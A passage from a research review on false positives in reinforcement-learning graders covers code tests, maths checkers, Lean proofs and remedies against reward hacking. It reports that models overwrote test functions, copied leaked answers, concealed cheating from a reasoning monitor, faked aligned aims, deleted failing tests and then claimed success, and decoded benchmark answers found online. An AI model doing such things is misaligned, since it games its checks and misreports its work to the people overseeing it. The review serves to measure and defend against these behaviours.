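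In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 attack 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The model received the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and proposed up to three patches per task meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference by running both on 6 to 12 inputs chosen by another model.

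The attacker passed 14 tasks, but on three of them its only passing patches were the correct fix. That left 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) where the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference. The first version of the audit did not compare the patches' behaviour with the reference and reported 28.6%, nearly the same figure that Gupta and Joshi cite. Rajan then repeated the attack three times with a stronger model, with and without the excerpt from the reference patch.

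| Attacker | Tasks where a passing patch differed from the reference | Tasks where it differed on a case described in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row used the same tests, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The right-hand column is the safer estimate, because a patch can differ from the reference on a case the issue does not cover and still be a valid fix. The last row is closest to training, because a policy in training does not have the reference patch either. However, the attacker had instructions to cheat, while a policy in training has to discover on its own which incorrect patches pass the tests.

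For R2E-Gym, Rajan could use only 16 of the 20 sampled tasks. The attacker passed four, but its passing patches on two of those may have been correct, and Rajan had not kept the files needed to check. The grader therefore accepted incorrect patches on between two and four of the 16 tasks, which is a very small sample.

The share of tasks with false positives varies widely among newer benchmarks. With Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, Rajan found false positives on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 from DeepSWE and 2 of 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1. Several were patches that checked for the inputs used in the tests and gave correct results only for those. The code for this trick differs from task to task, but the strategy is general, so a policy could learn it on one task and use it on others.

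### How many accepted patches are wrong

An attack shows how many tasks have a false positive that someone can find. Precision depends on how often patches from ordinary models are wrong when they pass the tests. That rate can be low even when many tasks are open to attack.

Rajan estimated how often patches that passed the tests were wrong in the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers had fine-tuned it on 5,016 records of an agent's work, each ending in a patch that passed the tests. Of 873 patches whose text differed from the reference, 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case that the issue described. A model reviewer judged that 6.9% of the 873 were wrong fixes and that most of the other differences were harmless. A second model reviewer agreed on nearly all of those wrong fixes and flagged others, so the rate is 6.4% if both must agree and 10.5% if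 either is enough, though no person labelled any of the cases.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a much higher figure by writing stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. These tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. Stronger tests can also reject correct work. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation, found 53 with new tests that required patches to match a particular behaviour of the reference patch, and revised or removed those tests.

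*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found a much lower rate on LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. The researchers took 216 patches that passed the tests but differed from the reference and submitted them to LeetCode, the website that hosts the original problems and has fuller tests. LeetCode rejected only four.

| Accepted patches | Share judged wrong | Basis for the judgement |
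|---|---|---|
| 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified (Yu and colleagues) | 19.8% | Failed stronger tests |
| Training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B (Rajan) | 6.9% | Different result on a described case, and a model's review |
| R2E-Gym training data (Rajan) | 5.4% | Same |
| Open-SWE-Traces training data (Rajan) | 2.3% | Similar, with a stricter review |
| Five leading models on DeepSWE (Rajan) | 0.9% | Similar, with agreement among three model reviews |
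| *Precise Debugging Benchmark* | 1.9% | Failed LeetCode's tests |

Different standards of proof may account for much of this variation. Rajan notes that TestJack, a system that writes new tests aimed at each passing submission, rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts it examined on DeepSWE, while Rajan's own audit rejected 0.9%. The two audits used different models and attempts, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly fifty-fold gap. TestJack rejects an attempt if it fails any new test that the reference patch passes. Rajan required a difference on a stated requirement and three separate verdicts, and describes the 0.9% as a lower bound.

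Human checks suggest that the less strict audits overcount false positives. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, another training set, using two families of language models to look for wrong patches and confirm them with counterexamples. Two of the paper's authors each reviewed 15 of the resulting false positives without seeing the models' verdicts. One agreed that 10 were wrong, and the other agreed that 12 were. Closer checking also lowered the count in Zhang's audit of MBPP.

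It is also hard to tell from public scores whether models benefit from weak tests. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, Rajan found that the models' solve rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap arose because Sonnet 5.5, like the submitted models, could pass only tasks that were passable at all. After allowing for that, Rajan found some evidence of a further effect, but only after combining three runs of the attack.

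### Answer checkers for mathematics

Auditing a mathematics checker is easier because an auditor can produce answers known to be right or wrong. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote each of 4,990 reference answers in equivalent forms, such as 0.5 for 1/2, so any rejection was a false negative. Xin also changed some answers by one, so any acceptance of those was a false positive. The audit covered four widely used checkers and 307,420 verdicts.

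| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Answers wrong by one accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser derived from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | None |
| Three-stage checker (text, number, algebra) | 87.3% | All, if the right answer was 10,000 or more |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | None |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | None |

The last two rows show the same software with different settings, which gave different verdicts on about half of the pairs. Under the default setting, differences in spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and even a full stop at the end of an answer could cause a rejection. The three-stage checker crashed or failed to return a verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent answers, but it did not reject any of those it judged.

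That checker's false positives came from its rule for comparing numbers. It accepts an answer x when the right answer is a if

|x − a| ≤ 0.0001 × |a|

For a right answer of 9,999, the permitted error is 0.9999, so 10,000 fails. For a right answer of 10,000, the permitted error is exactly 1, so 10,001 passes. Xin found that the checker accepted none of the off-by-one answers below this threshold and all of them above it. The overall acceptance rate of 16% depends only on the share of large numbers in the sample.

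The error is systematic, but it may be hard to exploit because a policy cannot control how large the correct answer is and must still come within 0.01% of it. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, one model collapsed when the grader accepted near misses, but not when the tolerance was this small. The problem might be worse for counting questions, where missing one case is a common mistake.

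Xin's percentages do not measure error rates in training, because language models do not produce the rewrites in these proportions and a policy can learn which form of answer the checker accepts. The errors are a greater concern for an engineer comparing published results, because a change of settings alone could alter a model's score.

### Formal proofs

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each proof, so engineers often treat Lean proofs as the safest source of rewards. However, the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the theorem as written in Lean, and the translation of the original problem into Lean may be wrong.

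In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. The software could prove a defect in 398 cases, for instance by finding a counterexample to the theorem or showing that its assumptions contradict each other. Neither figure is the number of faulty problems, because several versions share problems and one problem can trigger several warnings. Half of the 398 were in one benchmark, ProverBench, which declared statements as axioms, so a prover could cite them without proving them.

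A bad translation causes a false positive when it makes the theorem easier than the original problem. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where equality holds, but the Lean version left out the equality cases. In another, the assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed from them. Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a formula without an error message. For example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

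Other bad translations cause false negatives by making a theorem false, so no proof can pass. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and tested two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected ones and the other solved two. In a different benchmark, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the scores. The two kinds of fault can partly cancel out in a benchmark's average score.

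Careful human work reduces these mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that people translated and reviewed by hand. Audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found translation mistakes in 11 of them, and the researchers corrected these before release. Seven other theorems were false as stated in the published papers because they lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one.

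A fault in the software around the kernel matters more for training than a missing condition, because it can help a policy with every theorem instead of only one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that allowed a command to report success without a properly checked proof. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

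### Why graders err in different directions

An answer-matching rule rejects any answer that it cannot match to the reference. Its errors are mostly false negatives, because correct answers can take forms that the programmer did not anticipate, while wrong answers rarely match by chance. Gupta and Joshi report a rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones.

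A test suite does the opposite, because it accepts any program it finds no fault in. It can try only a limited number of inputs, and a wrong program may behave correctly on all of them. Model judges also lean towards accepting answers, probably because they respond to signs of quality that a wrong answer can share. On the same mathematics benchmark, one model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases as correct answers 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time.

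There are exceptions for every type of grader.

| Grader | Usual error | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching rules | Reject correct answers in unexpected forms | The numerical tolerance that Xin found |
| Tests | Accept wrong programs that fail only on untested inputs | Tests that demand one particular implementation |
| Model judges | Accept plausible wrong answers | AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones |

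*RoboBugBench* (2026) reports that in the reviews OpenAI commissioned to produce SWE-bench Verified, human reviewers flagged 61.1% of 1,699 candidate tasks because the tests might reject a valid fix. Rajan cites a later OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from the final set, of which at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. A benchmark can therefore have many false negatives as well as many false positives. A test might require a function name that the task doesn't state and also fail to check whether the function works.

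Tests written by language models are also often too strict. Rajan had a model write tests to block known false positives, and 61.9% of those that gave a clear result failed the reference patch. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a grader is too strict or too lenient depends on what it checks and who built it, not on its general type. Helff and colleagues' experiment supports this, because its logic checker was a fixed rule but still accepted lists of labels.

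An audit can also go out of date as the answers being graded change. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a judge that worked without reference answers. The judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, was 32% for weak models and 83% for strong ones. The study did not involve training, but a judge's false-positive rate might rise in a similar way as a policy improves during a run.

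### Exploitation during the training of frontier models

Audits find exploitable flaws in graders, and a few developers have described what their own models did when trained on graders with such flaws. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI reasoning model during training on programming tasks. The model learned to make tests report success without writing the code they were supposed to check. Some of these tricks worked across the whole set of tasks, so the model could reuse them like a stock phrase.

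The researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to monitor the policy's written reasoning, where the policy often stated its plan to cheat. This caught far more cheating than monitoring only the policy's actions. They then trained the policy with a penalty for reasoning that the monitor flagged. After enough of this training, the policy still exploited the tests but no longer revealed its plan in its reasoning. The monitor had become part of the grader, so cheating it missed was a new false positive.

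In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic examined how training that rewards exploits affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. They gave a model information about possible exploits and trained it on programming environments from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to those exploits. The model learned the exploits, as expected, but it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. For example, it pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage research code. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversational tests, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

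False positives can therefore do harm beyond the task where they occur. However, the study does not show how often normal training causes such harm, because the researchers supplied the information about exploits and chose vulnerable environments.

### Tests of finished models

Other researchers give finished models tasks that offer a chance to cheat and count how often the models take it. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, publishes such results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Most of the figures below come from the tracker, but the last comes from a news report, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

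| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so frontier models respond differently to openings. An average can still hide a specific weakness, because a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would also score 0.8%.

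According to Faisal, Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary, as well as tampering with the scorer. In one scenario, an agent meant to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using. Such behaviour could come from a false positive in training, but also from carelessness or a poor understanding of the task.

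Rates on other tests differ greatly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks where an agent could skip a check, infer the answer from nearby information or alter part of the grader. Gupta and Joshi report that exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3%. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks.

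Instructions and teammates' behaviour can considerably change how often a model cheats, even without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. In another experiment, agents that rarely cheated alone saw a teammate's cheat succeed, and 94% of them then cheated too. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of those that had not.

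Rates are lower in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. These rates do not contradict the higher ones, since most real tasks probably offer fewer openings to cheat than a test designed to contain one.

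### What a cheating rate measures

Cheating detectors are graders too, and they can both miss cheating and flag honest runs. Suppose a detector catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. If a model cheats in 1% of runs, the detector flags about 1.9% of all runs, and about half of those are honest. If the model cheats in 60% of runs, the detector flags 54.4%, and almost all of the flags are correct. A reported rate near 1% could therefore be mostly false alarms, but errors of this size could not produce a reported rate of 60% for an honest model. Missed cheating is the greater concern at high rates, and it can also make a dishonest model look honest.

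How well detectors work depends on the kind of cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detectors with human review on programming problems. A language model acting as judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating, and extra hidden tests added little. Judges have more trouble with a wrong program that happens to pass, which may be an honest mistake. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants cheats that a program can recognise, which makes detection reliable without relying on judgement, but only for those cheats.

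Testers also choose the scenarios. Gray Swan writes its own and keeps them private, which stops developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking whether they resemble normal work. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) treats METR's reports of cheating by frontier models as examples from particular tasks, not estimates of how common cheating is. That seems right for most of these tests, because no one has drawn the scenarios at random from real use. The tests can still show that a model sometimes cheats, and comparisons between models on the same scenarios are informative.

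A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. MIRI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing, then found the answers online and decoded them. Recognising the test led to more cheating in this case, but it could lead to less if a model has learned that testers penalise cheating. The test would then understate how often the model cheats in ordinary use. The conversational tests in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study were also misleading, because good behaviour in them did not carry over to work as an agent.

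Even an accurate low cheating rate would not show that the graders used in training were sound. A developer may have trained a model on faulty graders and then suppressed the cheating with later training. The model may also have learned from many wrong answers that were honest mistakes, like most of those in the MBPP experiment, and a cheating test would not count those. A high rate does not prove that a training grader was faulty either, since Vaid's agents changed their behaviour after a single example.

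The history of a training run is more direct evidence, but developers seldom publish it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) is an exception. Its developers audited their training environments before the run, but they kept finding faults as the policy became more capable. Some environments contained the answer where the policy could read it, and others had broken tasks. The team merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during the run.

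## Trials of remedies

The Avalon-M1 team could repair a fault only after finding it, and further training can expose the remaining faults. Researchers therefore need to test a remedy in a training run to show that it prevents exploitation. Of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, only seven tested a defence against exploitable false positives this way, each on one task or with a few models. The table lists those seven defences, then five from other studies.

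| Defence | What the policy could exploit |
|---|---|
| Retraining a model judge on known exploits | Empty answers and stray symbols |
| Using a judge that gives its verdict without written reasoning | Symbols and meaningless text |
| Renaming the objects in a puzzle | Lists of labels |
| Grading reasoning steps only when every answer fails | Errors of the model that grades the steps |
| Alternating with a correct grader | Planted faults in an arithmetic grader |
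| Removing hacked examples from earlier fine-tuning data | Tests that the policy could overwrite |
| Reducing the advantage of answers with internal signs of a shortcut | Tests that the policy could overwrite |
| Penalising or discarding detected exploits | Tests that the policy could overwrite |
| Fine-tuning only on answers that pass a detector | Leaked answers and guessable multiple-choice questions |
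| Refusing reward for malformed commands | Software that repaired the commands |
| Inoculation prompting | Tests that the policy could overwrite |
| Re-rendering robot scenes with irrelevant objects put back | A reward model that credited opening the wrong drawer |

In trials of the other remedies below, researchers either did not train a language model or did not test whether the remedy stopped a known exploit from spreading.

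### Searching a grader for false positives

Like ReQueST, fuzzing looks for false positives before a policy reaches them. It tests software by feeding it many awkward inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied it to graders for mathematics, code and tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software). For each subject, Ray wrote a faulty grader with common programming mistakes, such as treating the first number in an answer as the final answer, and a stricter grader. A program then generated altered answers. Any answer that the faulty grader accepted and the stricter one rejected was a candidate exploit.

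The faulty graders accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict graders accepted none of them. These rates do not predict what would happen in training, because Ray chose both the mistakes and the answers that exposed them. The trial is better evidence of which repairs mattered. In mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the false positives among 120 wrong answers from 100 to 28. A check for contradictory answers removed none of the remaining 28, but a tighter numerical tolerance removed them all.

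Ray used simple search programs rather than training a language model. The programs chose among ready-made answers and favoured those that scored well. With the faulty mathematics grader, one program reached an average reward of 0.97 although only 15% of its answers were correct. A language model would have to write the exploits itself, which may take much longer.

Ray also tried 100 mathematics cases on Math-Verify, one of the checkers that Xin audited. It accepted 10 of the 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right value without marking it as final. These are false positives only if the designers require the final answer to be marked. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and all 40 correct ones, but it could read only 76 of the 100 cases, while Math-Verify could read 90. A checker for tool calls also accepted no wrong cases, but only because it could not read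 any of them. A low false-positive rate in fuzzing therefore means little unless the grader also accepts correct work.

### Repairing tests

Once an auditor has a wrong patch that passes the tests, a language model can write a new test to block it. Rajan first relied on a second model to judge whether each new test would work. That model judged that the new tests repaired 7 of 8 faulty tasks, but when Rajan ran them, they had repaired only one. Gupta and Joshi cite 9 repairs out of 11, a count from the first version of the audit that Rajan has since corrected.

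Running the tests confirmed or refuted 61 of the judge's verdicts that a test blocked its target. Only 31 were right. Of the other 30, the test rejected the reference patch in 14 cases and accepted both the reference and the wrong patch in 16. Engineers can avoid the first kind of error by discarding any test that rejects the reference patch, but in the runs where Rajan did this, 16 of 42 verdicts were still wrong.

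Rajan's later procedure keeps a test only if the reference patch passes it and the wrong patch fails it. The procedure produced tests for 290 of the 324 wrong patches found in the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, and for all 9 found in Open-SWE-Traces. Each test blocks one known wrong patch, but it may miss others or reject valid patches.

Yu and colleagues wrote tests for code that the existing tests did not exercise, then generated plausible wrong patches and wrote tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for 50.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, although the researchers had to revise or remove some new tests that were too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* recommends measuring how many valid patches a stronger test suite still accepts, as well as how many wrong ones it rejects.

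Human repair is slow and incomplete. Rajan reports that the developers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks, or about 50 minutes per task. After this repair, Rajan's attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. In Zhang's MBPP experiment, a small audit helped direct the repairs, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the predicted false positives.

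*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether better tests produce a better policy, which none of the results above shows. The researchers had a language model examine 17,861 software tasks and write plausible wrong patches from the issue alone. On 5,351 tasks, such a patch passed the tests. The researchers then strengthened weak tests like these and compared training with and without the change. Stronger tests improved the policy's performance on new tasks but lowered its success rate on the training tasks, so an engineer who watched only the proxy reward would have concluded that the repair had made training worse. The trial involved ordinary weak tests, not a known exploit, so the benefit may have come from more accurate rewards in general.

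Liu and colleagues also encountered a false positive in training software that repairs malformed tool calls before running them, so an attempt can earn full reward despite the mistake. In a stress test on 160 tasks, a policy trained with such software collapsed by the 11th pass through the tasks. When the researchers ended attempts with invalid calls and gave them no reward, the policy collapsed at the 42nd pass. When they also checked the raw text before the software could repair it, the policy did not collapse. Other problems in the training system contributed to the instability, so the trial does not isolate the effect of this false positive.

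### Restricting access to the grader

Better tests do not help if a policy can read the answers or change the tests. Thaman compared how 13 finished models behaved in an ordinary environment and a hardened one. The hardened environment blocked access to grading files, verified each step of a task, randomised intermediate results and rejected badly formatted output. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs. Task success was 83.2% before hardening and 82.8% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

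In one run in the ordinary environment, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers beside the task and copied them. With the directory containing that file removed, it solved the task properly. Much of the benefit came from combining measures, since stricter handling of the grading process alone reduced exploits by 41.5%, and restricting file access alone reduced them by 36.9%.

The 0.8% covers only exploits that fixed rules could recognise in the models' logs. A policy training in the hardened environment would also make many more attempts than the finished models did, and might find a weakness they missed. Rajan cites another system that repeatedly attacks and repairs graders in a sandbox. It reduced the success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%, which is a large improvement, but many attacks still succeeded.

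### Retrained judges and relabelled tasks

Engineers can use the exploits they find to retrain a model judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a trial by Li, Wu and Liu, who searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers and then fine-tuned the judge on them. They trained policies against the original and retrained judges with ten random seeds. The mean number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because a few very bad runs had raised the mean.

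This is good evidence that retraining can stop an exploit during training, though only for one pair of policy and judge. A new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Retraining may have worked anyway because a trick that passes a tenth of the time earns less reward than trying to answer the question, except on the hardest questions.

Model judges also add computation. Huang and colleagues' combination of rules and a model improved accuracy by 2.3 points but lengthened training by 25.7%. TinyV, a small model that grades an answer only when the rules have rejected it, improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. It targets false negatives, and the TinyV paper does not report how many false positives it introduces.

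A relabelling check needs no judge. Renaming the trains in Helff and colleagues' logic puzzles stopped policies from earning reward with lists of labels. The check takes little extra computation, but someone has to know of a change that keeps correct answers correct and makes the exploit fail. For robots, Luo and colleagues found that re-rendering scenes with irrelevant objects returned to their places was such a change. Few open-ended questions allow one, and any exploit that still works after the change will earn reward.

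Engineers can also limit when a fallible grader affects training. Process reward models score the individual steps of an answer, and policies have learned to exploit them. In one run, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31%. Gupta and Joshi report that Agrawal, Liu and Huang avoided this by using the step scores only when every answer in a group had failed the ordinary check.

### Correcting for known error rates

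If the grader's errors are random and engineers know how common they are, they can adjust the rewards instead of repairing the grader. Let a be the false-negative rate and b the false-positive rate, so that J = 1 − a − b. On average, a correct answer receives a proxy reward of 1 − a and a wrong one receives b. The backward correction reverses this distortion:

corrected reward = (proxy reward − b) ÷ J

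The average corrected reward is then 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. If a is 10% and b is 20%, an accepted answer counts as 1.14 and a rejected one as −0.29. If both rates are 45%, the values are 5.5 and −4.5, so each error changes the reward much more and training becomes noisy.

The forward correction adjusts the weight of each answer in the update and needs only the false-negative rate. A simple version is:

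accepted answer: a

rejected answer: −(1 − a)

A correct answer then has an average weight of (1 − a) × a − a × (1 − a), which is zero. A wrong answer has an average weight of −J. The policy therefore moves away from wrong answers, and the probability they lose goes to correct ones.

Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues tested both corrections, estimating the false-negative rate during training by sending about a tenth of rejected answers to a small model. When the grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real graders, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Either correction must come after GRPO compares the answers in a group. The backward correction shifts and scales every reward in the same way, so if applied earlier, it would be cancelled when GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard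 deviation.

Both methods assume random errors because their arithmetic treats all correct answers alike and all wrong answers alike. Suppose the grader in the example above always accepts a stock phrase. With the backward correction, a wrong answer containing the phrase always gets a corrected reward of 1.14, while correct answers average 1.00. With the forward correction, the same wrong answer always gets a weight of 0.1, while correct answers average zero. Under either correction, the policy still gains more from the phrase than from a correct answer. As the phrase spreads, the false-positive rate also rises, so the backward correction's estimate of that rate goes out of date. Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction did not help when mistakes in the answer key matched the model's own errors, even when they supplied the true error rates. The studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed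 include no published test of either correction against an exploitable false positive.

### Trusting rejections more than acceptances

If a grader never rejects correct work, a is 0, and the forward correction gives accepted answers no weight at all. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, designed a training method for graders that come close to this. They describe a grader with two conditional probabilities:

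q_neg = probability that an answer is truly wrong, given that the grader rejected it

q_pos = probability that an answer is truly wrong, given that the grader accepted it

A perfect grader has a q_neg of 1 and a q_pos (1 minus precision) of 0. The table gives both values for answers from Qwen3-4B before training, along with the share of wrong answers each grader caught.

| Benchmark | Grader | q_neg | q_pos | Wrong answers caught |
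|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | Public tests | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| TACO | Public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | Checks of format and basic constraints | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench | The model checking its own answers | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

The method, called NOPO, lowers the probability of rejected answers and does not directly reward accepted ones. It pushes less strongly against a rejected answer once that answer is less likely than it was under a reference policy. NOPO also multiplies the update by the share of answers in the group that the grader accepted, so if 4 of 16 pass, the weight is 0.25. If none pass, the policy does not change, because the rejected answers don't show what would be better.

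With 16 attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 52.9% of problems after training with NOPO, compared with 48.9% after GRPO and 46.9% before training. GRPO was better when the model had only one attempt. On CodeContests, single-attempt accuracy was 37.2% with GRPO, 26.9% with NOPO and 25.0% before training. On LiveCodeBench, NOPO's single-attempt accuracy was slightly below the untrained model's. NOPO therefore suits a system that can try many answers and identify the right one, but identifying it is difficult with a grader that often accepts wrong answers.

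Training only on rejected answers does not stop false positives from spreading, because making rejected answers less likely raises the probability of other answers, including wrong ones that pass. In a simple policy-gradient method, subtracting 1 from every reward on a question does not change the expected update. Giving rejected answers −1 and accepted answers 0 therefore pushes the policy in the same average direction as giving them 0 and 1.

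NOPO differs from GRPO mainly in how much each question counts. When only one answer in 16 passes, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of about +3.9, whereas NOPO multiplies the whole group's update by 1/16. This should reduce the damage when the only accepted answer is a false positive. Xu and colleagues tested NOPO in training with ordinary false positives, but they did not plant a trigger or measure whether one spread. Their gains may come as much from more varied answers as from protection against false positives.

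### Alternating with a correct grader

Decoupled feedback helps in theory because it adds information that does not share the first source's errors. Egashira and colleagues tested a practical version in their arithmetic task, using the correct grader at regular intervals and a faulty one the rest of the time.

When the faulty grader alone had caused a plateau, using the correct grader every tenth step mostly removed the problem, though training was still delayed. Occasional use of the correct grader only slowed a collapse, and the researchers had to use it every second step to prevent one. Each run included 128,000 answers, so the correct grader would have to judge 12,800 of them if used every tenth step and 64,000 if used every second step. Checking that many sums costs nothing, but paying a person to judge that many answers could be very expensive.

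The policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work, and the false-positive rate still rose to 100% on steps with the faulty grader. That grader then gave every answer the same score, which provided no learning signal, so nearly all further learning came from the correct grader. Keeping the trigger may be acceptable if it is a harmless opening word, but a company would probably not want a model that tries to alter the tests each time it writes a correct program.

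### Penalising or discarding detected exploits

Engineers may not notice an exploit until a policy starts using it. They can then build a detector and either subtract reward from the answers it flags or leave those answers out of the update.

An open-source training environment built from LeetCode programming problems allows a direct comparison of remedies. It has a fault that engineers could introduce by accident. The model can define its own version of the function that runs the tests, and this version replaces the real one. The prompt names the function but doesn't mention the loophole. Before training, Qwen3-4B exploited the fault, or tried to, in only 0.09% of answers. At 256 answers per step, that is about one answer every four steps. The model learned the exploit after 80 to 100 steps of GRPO. By the end of the 200-step runs, it cheated in about 79% of its answers to new problems,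 and in another 14% it gave a correct program but replaced the test function anyway.

This is clearer evidence about rare false positives than the experiments with planted words, because the exploit initially appeared in fewer than one answer in a thousand. One outside user reproduced the hacking, but another saw almost none.

The researchers did three training runs for each combination of response and detector. One detector was always right, because the environment records the truth. Another was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and the third was Claude Haiku 4.5 acting as a judge. The table shows how many runs ended in widespread hacking.

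| Detector | Flagged answers penalised | Flagged answers discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Probe | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Language-model judge | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Discarding is weaker because it removes the reward for an exploit without discouraging related behaviour. Even with the perfect detector, the model kept replacing the tests in answers that were otherwise correct, and hacking gradually rose to 0.9%. Discarding can also make a breakout worse, because once a detector removes more than half of a batch, the few exploits it misses have a large influence on the update.

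A penalty fails if it is too small for the detector's error rate. In this environment, a program that passed earned 3.0 points, and any properly formatted answer earned 0.5. A detected exploit lost the 3.0 points. With a simulated detector that missed one exploit in ten, an exploit earned on average:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

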